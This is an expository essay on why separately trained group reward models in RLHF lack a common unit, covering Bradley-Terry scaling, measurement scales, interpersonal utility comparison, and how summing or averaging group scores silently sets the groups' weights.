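# Fairness between groups whose reward model scores share no common unit

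## Group reward models and what their scores can mean

A reward model gives numerical scores to a language model's responses. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train the language model. They usually use one reward model for everybody. Where groups of people want different things, a developer can instead train a separate reward model on each group's choices, but then has to decide how to weigh one group's scores against another's. A response might score 3 with one group and 0 with another. Whether giving that response is fair depends partly on what a point is worth in each group, and choices between responses carry no information about that. Economists and philosophers call the older form of this problem interpersonal comparisons of utility.

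### How people's choices shape a language model

A language model takes a prompt, such as a question or a conversation so far, and produces a response by sampling from a probability distribution over possible responses. Researchers therefore treat it as a policy, a rule that assigns such a distribution to each prompt.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, to produce responses people like better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model on these choices. In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A KL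 penalty with strength λ keeps the new policy close to a reference policy, typically the model from the first step. RLHF is now one of several stages in training an assistant, and Lambert credits it mostly with shaping style and teaching preferences that are hard to quantify.

Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to recognise a good response than to specify one in advance, and easier to pick between two responses than to score either. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a single reward model treats the people who supply comparisons as interchangeable. If two of them pick differently, the training procedure assumes there is one common truth and treats the difference as noise around it.

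### Why a developer might train one model per group

Some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than noise. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One user base prefers a reply that affirms the user's faith, and another prefers a secular reply about healing taking time. Neither is mistaken, so more data would not resolve the disagreement.

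In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a standard reward model on pooled data and checked how often it predicted the choices of users with common and with rare preferences. On one benchmark it got 87.9% of the majority's choices right and 56.7% of the minority's. On another it got 78.8% and 31.5%. The last result is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the model had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to people who wanted the opposite. As an alternative to separate models, a single model with extra weight on minority data reached about 73% for the minority on both benchmarks, though on the second it was about two points less accurate for the majority than the pooled model.

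In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Deepak and colleagues (2026) built one reward model per group. They started from a general-purpose reward model and tuned a copy for each of seven countries on comparisons made by people in that country. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. Accuracy rose nine points for Mexico but fell two for South Africa, so the benefit looks real but modest and uneven.

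There is also demand for regional or "sovereign" language models, such as Nanda for Hindi and Jais for Arabic. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, note that such models often pick up the local language and keep American values. Their response was to turn a long-running international values survey into roughly 500,000 synthetic comparisons covering 20 countries, and to tune separate language models for five of them. (They tuned on the comparisons directly, with no reward model in between, but the reason for splitting the data is the same.)

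A group can be a country or a cluster of people with similar demographics or patterns of choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2025 paper on representing disagreement, describes methods that fit one reward function to each such cluster. It warns that the clusters may be less stable than the methods require, and that a person's membership can be unclear. The survey by Zhang and colleagues supports this warning. It asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses to everyday prompts and found a wide spread of values within every country. So a group reward model already averages over people who disagree, and comparing people within a group raises the same difficulties as comparing groups. Zhao and colleagues add that separate models take more storage and computing, and that a developer often doesn't know which group a new user belongs to.

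### From choices to scores

The step from choices to numbers usually goes through the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 with scores he called "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. For a given prompt, it assumes that every response $s$ has a score $r(s)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $s$ to another response $t$ is

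$$P(s \succ t) = \sigma\big(r(s) - r(t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(s) - r(t))}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training a reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine a zero point, and statisticians set one by convention. They can require the scores to sum to zero or fix one response's score at zero.

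The formula also restricts how preferences can combine. Three responses have three pairwise probabilities but only two independent score gaps, so the third probability follows from the other two. No Bradley-Terry scores fit someone who prefers rock to scissors, scissors to paper and paper to rock. But even if the formula described every group perfectly, the problem of comparing groups would remain, as a small example shows.

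### Two groups and three responses

Take the message about a loss, and three possible responses: x appeals to faith, y is secular, and z offers some of each. Group A's reward model scores x at 3, z at 2 and y at 0. Group B's reward model scores x at 0, z at 0.8 and y at 1. (The numbers are invented.) The formula converts the gaps into choices:

| Pair | Gap for A | What A prefers | Gap for B | What B prefers |
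|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 3 | x, 95% of the time | 1 | y, 73% of the time |
| x and z | 1 | x, 73% of the time | 0.8 | z, 69% of the time |
| z and y | 2 | z, 88% of the time | 0.2 | y, 55% of the time |

The groups rank the responses in opposite orders, with z in the middle for both. For B, z is nearly as good as y. For A, z is clearly worse than x, but closer to x than to y.

We can conclude that A has three times as much at stake between x and y as B does only if both groups' scores use the same unit.

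### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much their numbers can change without losing any of the information they represent.

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal. Its numbers show only which minerals are harder than others, so any renumbering that keeps the order carries the same information. Three minerals numbered 1, 2, 3 could equally be numbered 1, 10, 500.

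Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. The unit and zero of each are conventions, and converting between them means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Twenty degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as ten, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Conversion does preserve ratios of differences. The rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18).

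Length is measured on a ratio scale. It has a true zero and only the unit is arbitrary, so a plank that is twice as long as another in feet is also twice as long in metres. Absolute temperature is also measured on a ratio scale.

For a single group, it is reasonable to treat Bradley-Terry scores as an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. The zero is arbitrary because the formula uses only differences between scores. The unit is arbitrary only if the steepness of the logistic curve can change too. If B's scores were multiplied by five and the curve stayed the same, the formula would predict that B chooses y over x 99% of the time, where the data show 73%. With a curve five times flatter, the multiplied scores fit the same choices exactly. The comparisons therefore determine the odds of a choice, but not how much it matters to the people making it. B's members may choose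 y only 73% of the time because they care little, or because they care a lot and choose erratically. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning theory, accordingly advises against reading a raw reward score as an absolute utility.

Some claims about B are true whatever unit and zero point its scores use. On B's scores, moving from x to z is worth four times as much as moving from z to y (0.8 against 0.2). Multiplying every score by five changes these gains to 4 and 1, which have the same ratio.

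### Comparing one group with another

Claims that compare the two groups are less reliable. If one town has a Celsius thermometer and another has a Fahrenheit one, and neither is labeled as Celsius or Fahrenheit, someone reading them can tell whether each town warmed more today than yesterday, but not which town is hotter or which warmed more.

Those two missing facts correspond to two kinds of comparison in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. A level comparison is a claim that one group is better or worse off than another, and a unit comparison is a claim that one group's gain is larger or smaller than another group's loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines both formally for individuals, with a unit comparison expressed as the ratio of one person's change in welfare to another's.

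In the example, the data support neither kind of comparison. If the developer serves z and each group's lowest score is set to zero, as above, A scores 2 and B scores 0.8, so A looks better off. If each group's highest score is set to zero instead, A's scores for x, z and y become 0, −1 and −3, and B's become −1, −0.2 and 0. Under z, A now scores −1 and B scores −0.2, so B looks better off, though both versions predict exactly the same choices. The unit comparison has the same problem. If the developer serves y instead of x, A loses 3 and B gains 1, so A's loss is larger than B's gain. With B's scores multiplied by five, B gains 5, which is larger than A's loss.

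Rescaling means making such changes separately for each group $g$, replacing its scores by

$$r'_g(s) = a_g\, r_g(s) + b_g, \qquad a_g > 0,$$

where each group may have its own $a_g$ and $b_g$. This suggests a test for any rule that takes the groups' scores and picks a response or a policy. A rule passes the invariance test if no group-by-group rescaling can change its verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the same requirement as respect for "cardinal measurability with no interpersonal comparability". Stevens had applied the idea to statistics: the case at the median of a set of data remains the median case under any order-preserving change of scale, whereas an item at the mean is sure to stay there only under a change of unit and zero.

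Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) observe in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total, although that person's favourite policy stays the same. A rule whose choice changes when one group's scores are rescaled or shifted is not necessarily unjust, but it needs a unit or a zero from somewhere other than the comparisons. A developer who applies it to the raw scores anyway weights the groups without having decided how.

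Kenneth Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule based on rankings alone can meet all of these conditions: it handles every possible combination of preferences, produces a complete and consistent collective ranking, follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two options without regard to the others, and gives nobody the power of a dictator. Amartya Sen later showed that the result still holds when each person's scores also show how strong their preferences are, as long as no common scale connects one person's scores to another's. Any rule that passes the invariance test must therefore violate at least one of Arrow's conditions.

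Suppose the developer has to choose one response for everyone who sends the message about a loss. Group A ranks x first, group B ranks y first, and both rank z second. All three responses are therefore Pareto-efficient, meaning that no switch between them helps one group without hurting the other. Which response should the developer choose?

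## How a group's scores get their unit

A's scores run from 0 to 3 and B's only from 0 to 1. A's scores may be more spread out because its members feel more strongly, in which case they have more at stake and the spread is a reason to choose x. But members of A may also just choose more consistently or agree with each other more, or the developer may have trained their reward model for longer.

### Utility measured in units of noise

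Start with a group whose members all want the same things, and let $u(s)$ be how much response $s$ is worth to them. People don't always pick the response that is worth more to them. They skim, get tired or click the wrong button. The usual way to represent this is to add a random error to each utility at the moment of choice, so that a person picks $s$ over $t$ when

$$u(s) + \tau\varepsilon_s > u(t) + \tau\varepsilon_t.$$

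Here $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are random draws and $\tau$ is the size of the noise. If the difference between the two draws follows the standard logistic distribution, the chance of choosing $s$ is

$$P(s \succ t) = \sigma\left(\frac{u(s) - u(t)}{\tau}\right) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u(s) - u(t))\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

The number β is the group's choice consistency. Now multiply every utility and the noise by the same positive number $c$:

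$$\frac{c\,u(s) - c\,u(t)}{c\,\tau} = \frac{u(s) - u(t)}{\tau}.$$

Every choice probability is the same in both cases, so collecting more comparisons would not help. More data only gives a better estimate of those probabilities.

The Bradley-Terry formula has no $\tau$ because the model sets the noise scale to one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states this assumption explicitly when it derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the utilities can absorb the noise constant. So the fitted score is $r(s) = \beta u(s)$ plus a constant, and one point on a group's scale is one unit of that group's own noise.

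In the example, A's gap between x and y is 3 and B's is 1. Both groups could still have the same amount at stake. If β is 1/2 for A and 1/6 for B, each gap stands for 6 units of utility. If B's β were 1/10 instead, its gap would stand for 10 units, and B would have more at stake than A.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example with simulated labellers. Doubling a labeller's noise has the same effect as halving every difference in quality, so a labeller who was right about a pair 90% of the time is now right 75% of the time. A reward model fitted to the noisier labels would show a gap of 1.10 between the pair's scores instead of 2.20, although the labeller's values have not changed.

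Researchers who need definite numbers get them by adding a convention. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer from a user's choices how much weight the user puts on each of several qualities of a text. They face the same ambiguity between weights and noise, and remove it by requiring the weights to sum to one. This is fine for personalising a model to one user, but it would not support a comparison between users, because two people whose weights both sum to one may not care equally about the outcome.

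Some methods do estimate how reliable each annotator is, which may look like a way around the problem. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes several of these. They assume that all annotators share the same underlying scores, so that someone who keeps departing from those scores counts as unreliable. Groups with separate reward models have no shared scores to depart from. (A developer could also just assume that every group has the same β, but the comparisons cannot confirm it.)

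Noise may also vary from pair to pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who attend to only part of what they read and otherwise fall back on a default, such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats. If attention varies between pairs, there may be no set of scores that fits the choices. If the default is consistent, Bradley-Terry scores can fit the choices perfectly and still rank some pairs in the opposite order to what people would prefer on reflection. The paper shows that, without further assumptions, many combinations of reward, attention and defaults explain the same choices equally well.

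### An older problem in statistics

The Bradley-Terry model is a kind of logistic regression, where social scientists ran into the same difficulty. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) analyzes the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists to associate professor. In separate regressions, each additional published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, so an article appeared to help women half as much as men.

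But the other coefficients were smaller for women too, by between 14% and 75%. Allison points out that a logistic coefficient is the underlying effect divided by the spread of everything the model leaves out. Women's careers varied more in that period, so unmeasured factors may have mattered more for them, and this alone would shrink every coefficient. Allison then fitted a model with the same underlying effects for both sexes but different amounts of unexplained variation. The estimated unexplained spread was 26% lower for men, and the evidence that any effect differed by sex was no longer significant (p = 0.13). The first comparison was therefore not evidence of unequal treatment, though this doesn't show that women were treated equally, and Allison warns against drawing conclusions about promotion from such a simplified example.

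Allison could not let both the effects and the unexplained variation differ freely between men and women, because many combinations of the two would then fit equally well. To separate them, he had to assume that at least one effect was the same for both groups.

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere made the same point about models of consumer choice. If two groups want the same things and differ only in noise, one group's coefficients should all be the same multiple of the other's. Their procedure first checks for that pattern, and the multiple measures how noisy one group is relative to the other only if the pattern holds. Groups A and B fail this check because they rank the three responses in opposite orders, and no positive multiple can reverse a ranking. This kind of disagreement also gives a developer a reason to train separate models.

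Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, think this worry is usually misplaced. Most researchers want to know about the outcome itself, such as who gets promoted, and a logistic regression can estimate that correctly for each group. In Kuha and Mills's view, the problem arises only for researchers interested in an unobserved quantity behind the outcome, such as utility in models of choice, who should then try to measure it better. This seems right. A group reward model can predict which reply the group will pick without a common unit, but weighing A's loss against B's gain requires one because it compares their unobserved utilities.

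### How disagreement shrinks a group's scores

Members of a real group want different things, and this affects the spread even if nobody ever makes a mistake. As Sun and colleagues explain, the usual reading of Bradley-Terry in reward modelling is that each annotator's choice is fixed and the randomness comes from which annotator happens to get the question. Suppose, then, that every member always picks the same response from a pair, and that a share $p$ of the group favours x over y. The model reproduces that share by setting

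$$r(x) - r(y) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The majority margin, the share for x minus the share against, is given for comparison:

| Share favouring x | Score gap | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100% | no finite value | 1 |

How strongly people feel doesn't affect the calculation. The gaps would still be 0.41 and 2.20 if everyone in the 60% group cared desperately and everyone in the 90% group were nearly indifferent.

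Some shrinkage is reasonable, though. If everybody has the same amount at stake, switching from y to x in the 90% group helps 90 people out of 100 and hurts 10, for a net benefit to 80. In the 60% group, the net benefit is to 20. The first group should therefore count four times as much as the second, but the scores make it count 5.4 times as much. The distortion gets worse near unanimity, since going from 90% to 99% raises the net benefit by less than a quarter but more than doubles the gap in scores. Even on the assumption most favourable to using the scores this way, they exaggerate the stakes of groups whose members nearly all agree.

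Members can also agree on which response is better but differ in how reliably they choose it. If half of a group have a personal gap of 1 and the other half have a gap of 5, the first half choose x 73% of the time and the second half 99%. The group as a whole then chooses x 86% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 1.83, well below the average personal gap of 3. This is Allison's shrinkage again, but here the unexplained variation is between people.

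The size of a group's scores depends on who is included in the group. If the 60% group is split into two equal halves, one where 90% favour x and one where 30% do, the first half has a gap of 2.20 and the second a gap of 0.85 in the other direction. Nobody has changed their mind, but the gap in the first half's model is more than five times as large as the original group's. Methods that cluster people with similar choices should tend to have this effect, because the members of each resulting group agree more with each other.

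In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) estimate strength of preference from agreement between annotators and from response time, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. They stress that both signals are noisy and confounded. For example, a quick answer may only mean that the annotator reads quickly. Their method therefore compares signals only within sets of similar comparisons, such as those made by a single annotator, and uses only the signals' order, not their size. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% as much data. These signals can thus help to work out which of one person's preferences are stronger. However, they were not designed to show whether one person's preferences are stronger than another's, and the method's precautions suggest that using them that way would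 be unwise.

In the last row of the table, all $n$ comparisons favour x, so the log-likelihood of a gap $d$ is $n \ln \sigma(d)$. This rises towards zero as $d$ grows but never reaches it, so a larger gap always fits better and the estimate goes to infinity. Fang and colleagues note that the same happens to the estimated score of any option that beats every opponent it faces.

Lester Ford worked out the exact condition for a unique finite solution in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) states that such a solution exists only if, for every way of dividing the options into two sets, some option in the second set has beaten some option in the first. If a division fails this test, either nobody has compared options across the two sets, or one set has never won against the other.

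Typical reward-model data falls far short of this condition. According to Sun and colleagues, each response usually appears in just one comparison, so it has either won all of its comparisons or lost all of them. If each response had its own freely adjustable score, none of the scores would settle at a finite value. Real reward models address this by scoring all responses with one neural network, so that a response's score also depends on how similar responses fared. Even so, keeping the scores finite depends largely on the training procedure.

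### Why the scores follow win rates

With more than two responses, win rates determine the scores. The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly drawn member of the group prefers it to another response drawn at random. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that unrestricted Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. "Unrestricted" means that the developer knows the true share of the group that prefers each response in every pair, and can give every response any score, without a network tying the scores together. The theorem also requires a finite best fit to exist.

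The proof is short. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws both responses in a comparison. Training looks for the scores that minimise

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s,t \sim D}\big[P(s \succ t)\,\ln \sigma(r(s) - r(t))\big].$$

Consider what happens when $r(s)$ rises slightly, and write $d$ for $r(s) - r(t)$. In the share $P(s \succ t)$ of comparisons that $s$ wins against $t$, the log-likelihood rises at rate $1 - \sigma(d)$. In the rest, it falls at rate $\sigma(d)$. The net rate is

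$$P(s \succ t)\,(1 - \sigma(d)) - (1 - P(s \succ t))\,\sigma(d) = P(s \succ t) - \sigma(d).$$

At the best fit $r^*$, this must average to zero over all rivals, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[P(s \succ t)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(s) - r^*(t))\big].$$

The left side is the Borda score of $s$. The right side is the same increasing function of $r^*(s)$ for every response. So one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score, which completes the proof. Zermelo's 1929 work already contained the equation, though he assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true, which the theorem doesn't require.

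The fitted model matches each response's overall win rate, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Suppose 55% of some group rank x first, then z, then y, and the other 45% rank z first, then y, then x. Then z beats x 45% of the time and y 100% of the time, so its Borda score, the average of the two, is 0.725. The Borda scores of x and y are 0.55 and 0.225. Fitting the model gives scores of about 0.53 for z, 0 for x and −0.99 for y. The model therefore predicts that the group prefers z to x 63% of the time, although 55% of the group prefers x.

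The theorem covers only the order of the fitted scores, but the same equation also determines their spread. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the fit, the Borda scores for a given set of rivals determine every fitted score up to an added constant. The spread then depends only on win rates, so two groups with the same Borda scores over the same responses would get the same gaps between fitted scores, however strongly their members felt.

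Halpern and colleagues observe that many prominent systems remove even that information by replacing the annotators' split on each pair with a single majority-vote label before training. This changes the ranking rule to Copeland's, which orders responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the example, x would now come first, because it narrowly beats both others. The labels also make every pair look unanimous, so a 55% majority and a 99% majority become the same data. In this example, the scores then have no finite best fit, and the training procedure alone determines how far apart they end up.

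### Training choices that move the scale

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how Bradley-Terry training tends to push predicted probabilities towards 1, and proposes an extra training term to limit the growth of the gaps between scores. Any such penalty, known as regularisation, affects the unit.

A simple case shows how. Suppose all $n$ comparisons from a group favour x over y, and the developer subtracts half the squared gap from the log-likelihood to keep the gap finite. The best gap then solves

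$$n\,(1 - \sigma(d)) = d.$$

The gap is 1.6 with 10 comparisons, 3.4 with 100, and 5.2 with 1,000. Two equally unanimous groups could therefore get scores that differ by a factor of three because one supplied more data. If the developer averages the log-likelihood over comparisons instead of summing it, the strength of the penalty determines the gap and the amount of data no longer affects it.

With no penalty, the gap depends on when training stops. For a single unanimous pair under plain gradient ascent (repeatedly nudging the gap in the direction that improves the fit), the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, adding about 2.3 points for each tenfold increase. A real reward model cannot adjust each gap independently, so these numbers shouldn't be taken as predictions. They do suggest that two groups' models need the same stopping rule and the same penalty before anyone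 draws strong conclusions from their relative spread. Even then, the same settings can have different effects on datasets of different sizes.

The form of the labels also affects the scores. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, compares standard training with training that also uses pairs labelled as ties. With ties included, the top-scoring videos stood out less from the rest of their batch, measured after subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Those steps already remove the zero and the unit, so a training choice can change the shape of the score distribution as well as its scale. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore would not make two models' scores equivalent.

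Choosing where zero falls, called centring, is a separate decision from choosing the unit. The two usual conventions are to set a reference option's score to zero or to make all the scores sum to zero. Wu and colleagues recommend the second because it minimises the total variance of the estimated scores, whereas a badly chosen reference option adds its own uncertainty to all the others. This is a good statistical reason, but it doesn't establish that zero means the same level of welfare in each group's model.

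A reward model also has a separate zero for every prompt. Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for prompts about grief, but not cooking, would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. Sun and colleagues argue that people should also compare responses to different prompts. That would give all prompts a shared zero within one group's model, but not across groups.

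*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found these prompt-level differences in practice by scoring identical responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The reward model gave systematically higher scores under the white and male versions. This offset would not affect a training method that only compares responses to the same prompt, but a developer who averages scores over many prompts to see which group is better off could mistake it for a difference in welfare.

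The meaning of a point may also vary between prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the same reward score can correspond to one probability of a good response for a coding question and a different probability for a creative writing prompt. It adds that scores drift during reinforcement learning as the language model improves and produces different responses. A conversion between two groups' scores that was adequate at the start of training might therefore be inadequate by the end.

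There is some direct evidence that scores vary for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with identical settings. The models gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Part of this variation could come from shifts in the zero, which don't affect any predicted choice, so the result doesn't measure how much the unit varies. It does show that we can't rely on a second training run to reproduce a raw score.

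*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 reward models but did not compare their average score gaps, because each model has its own scale. It compared models only on measures that rescaling cannot change, such as how often a model scores the better response higher.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published the measurement that would help most with separately trained group reward models. It would involve training several models for each group, scoring one fixed set of responses with all of them, and checking whether the spread of scores differs more between groups than between training runs for the same group.

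## Adding group scores, and the weights this brings in

The simplest way to combine the groups' scores is to add them and serve the response with the highest total. In the example, x gets 3, z gets 2.8 and y gets 1, so the developer would serve x. The total for x is only 0.2 higher than the total for z, and both totals combine units from two separate training runs. Adding the scores still looks even-handed, because each group's scores enter the total once.

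### Why rescaling a group changes its weight

Suppose the developer gives each group $g$ a weight $w_g$ and ranks responses by

$$T(s) = \sum_g w_g\, r_g(s).$$

If we rescale each group's scores, replacing $r_g$ by $a_g r_g + b_g$, the total becomes

$$T'(s) = \sum_g (w_g a_g)\, r_g(s) + \sum_g w_g b_g.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it shifts all the totals equally and cannot change their order. The arbitrary zero in each group's scores therefore doesn't affect how a sum ranks the responses.

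The multiplier $a_g$ does matter, because multiplying a group's scores by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying its weight by $c$. Only the product of the multiplier and the weight affects the choice, so "equal weights" has no meaning until something fixes the units. In the example, the developer set both weights to 1. Someone who first rescaled each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 would describe the same rule as giving A three times B's weight, and neither description is more accurate. Weights based on population have the same problem. Doubling B's weight because B has twice as many members works only if the two groups' points were already comparable.

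If B's scores are multiplied by $c$ and A's are left alone, the total for x stays at 3, the total for z becomes $2 + 0.8c$, and the total for y becomes $c$. Response z overtakes x when $c$ exceeds 1.25, and y overtakes z when $c$ exceeds 10.

| $c$ | Total for x | Total for z | Total for y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 1 | x |
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 2 | z |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | z |
| 12 | 3 | 11.6 | 12 | y |

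Any of the three responses can win, and B's comparisons fit every version of B's scores equally well. The raw scores correspond to $c = 1$, which is close to the first threshold, so multiplying B's scores by just over 1.25 would change the choice, and training choices could easily have that effect. For the unanimous pair in the discussion of regularisation, going from 10 comparisons to 1,000 tripled the gap.

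A fitted score is the underlying utility times β, which measures how consistently a group's members choose, so adding raw scores gives more weight to the group that chooses more consistently. To remove that weight, the developer would have to divide each group's scores by its β, which here means setting $c$ to A's β divided by B's. If A's β is 1/2, then $c$ is 3 when B's β is 1/6 and 5 when B's β is 1/10. The corrected sum favours z in both cases. So if either guess about β is right, the raw sum picks x only because A's members choose more consistently, which seems a poor reason to give them more say.

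Because the middle range is wide, a developer who knows only that one of B's points is worth between 1.25 and 10 of A's knows enough to choose z. Adding the scores therefore requires some comparison of their units, but not always an exact one.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give an example with two equally large populations choosing between options a and b. Everyone's utility for b is zero. In the first population, 90% have a utility of 1 for a and the rest have −1. In the second, 30% have 1 and 70% have −1. The average utilities for a are 0.8 and −0.4, so a has the higher total. Multiplying the second population's utilities by any number above 2 reverses this result, although everyone would still make the same choices. If they are tripled, for example, the second average becomes −1.2 and b has the higher total.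 Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey write that the scale is entirely at the discretion of the planner or analyst. With group reward models the problem may be worse, because the training procedure can set the scale without anyone choosing it.

Their own proposal is to average choice probabilities instead of utilities. The first population chooses option a 90% of the time and the second 30%, so society would choose a with probability 0.6. Tripling anyone's utilities doesn't change this number. The drawback is that society sometimes picks the option with the lower total utility, whatever the true units are.

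### Adding scores during training

Because of the KL penalty, RLHF doesn't simply pick the response with the highest total. For one prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,T(s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s \pi(s) \ln\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}.$$

The first part rewards high totals and the second charges for departing from the reference policy. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, so $T(s) - \lambda \ln(\pi(s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(s))$ has to be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

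$$\pi(s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{T(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Actual training only approximates this formula, but it shows where the units go. Adding a constant to one group's scores multiplies every response's term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. A multiplier doesn't cancel. With a reference policy that gives x, z and y equal probability, and λ set to 1, the results are:

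| | x | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores added | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| B's scores doubled first | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

When the developer picks a single response, every $c$ between 1.25 and 10 leads to z. Under the penalty, the odds of z against x are $\exp((0.8c - 1)/\lambda)$, so any change in $c$ changes the policy, even within that range.

Adjusting λ cannot fix this. A multiplier that all groups share is fairly harmless, because doubling every group's scores has the same effect as halving λ, which developers tune anyway. (Likewise, averaging two groups' scores instead of adding them is equivalent to doubling λ, and gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16.) But with an even reference policy, x is more likely than z at every λ under the raw scores, and doubling only B's scores makes it less likely than z at every λ.

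### A published method that averages

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model for each user and then combines the models into one. The users' models share a set of learned features, and each user has a personal vector that determines how much each feature counts. Doubling the length of a user's vector doubles all of that user's score gaps, so the vector's length acts as the user's weight when the models are averaged.

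The method caps every user's vector at the same maximum length and keeps every user's rewards between the same two bounds. But one user's scores might fill the whole range while another's fill a tenth of it, and the second user would then count for about a tenth as much in the average. Park and colleagues describe no step that rescales each user's scores before combining them. Rescaling would at least set the weights by a deliberate convention instead of by accident.

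The plain average is one member of a family of rules they consider:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i(s)}\right).$$

This becomes the average of the $N$ users' scores as α approaches zero, the lowest score as α goes to minus infinity, and the highest as α goes to plus infinity. Park and colleagues cite as an advantage of the family that shifting the rewards doesn't change the choice. For the plain average this holds even if each user's scores shift by a different amount, but for any other finite α it holds only if all users' scores shift by the same amount, because adding $b_i$ to one user's scores multiplies that user's term by $e^{\alpha b_i}$. With α at 1, an arbitrary shift of one point multiplies the user's weight by 2.7, so under these rules too, an arbitrary choice of zero can affect the weights.

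They also prove a result that strengthens the case for averaging. It assumes that each user picks a response from a list with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. Averaging the scores is then equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the users' choice probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. In the example, A would pick x, z and y with probabilities 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and B with 0.17, 0.37 and 0.46. The rescaled geometric means are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, the same policy that averaging gave above.

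A developer who only wants to pool the groups' choices in this way needs no common unit of utility, because the choice probabilities determine the score gaps. But it is then hard to call the result fair for balancing gains against losses. A geometric mean gives great influence to the people who choose most decisively, who aren't necessarily the ones who care most. For example, A almost never picks y, which holds y's pooled probability to 0.16, while an ordinary average of the two probabilities would be about 0.25.

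Their experiments don't really test what happens when people's units differ. One experiment trained reward models for five annotators, using 5,373 comparisons from each. The equal amounts of data were meant to balance the samples, but they also remove one possible source of unequal scales. The experiment on combining models used three reward models for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries, so it averaged qualities of a text rather than different people's preferences.

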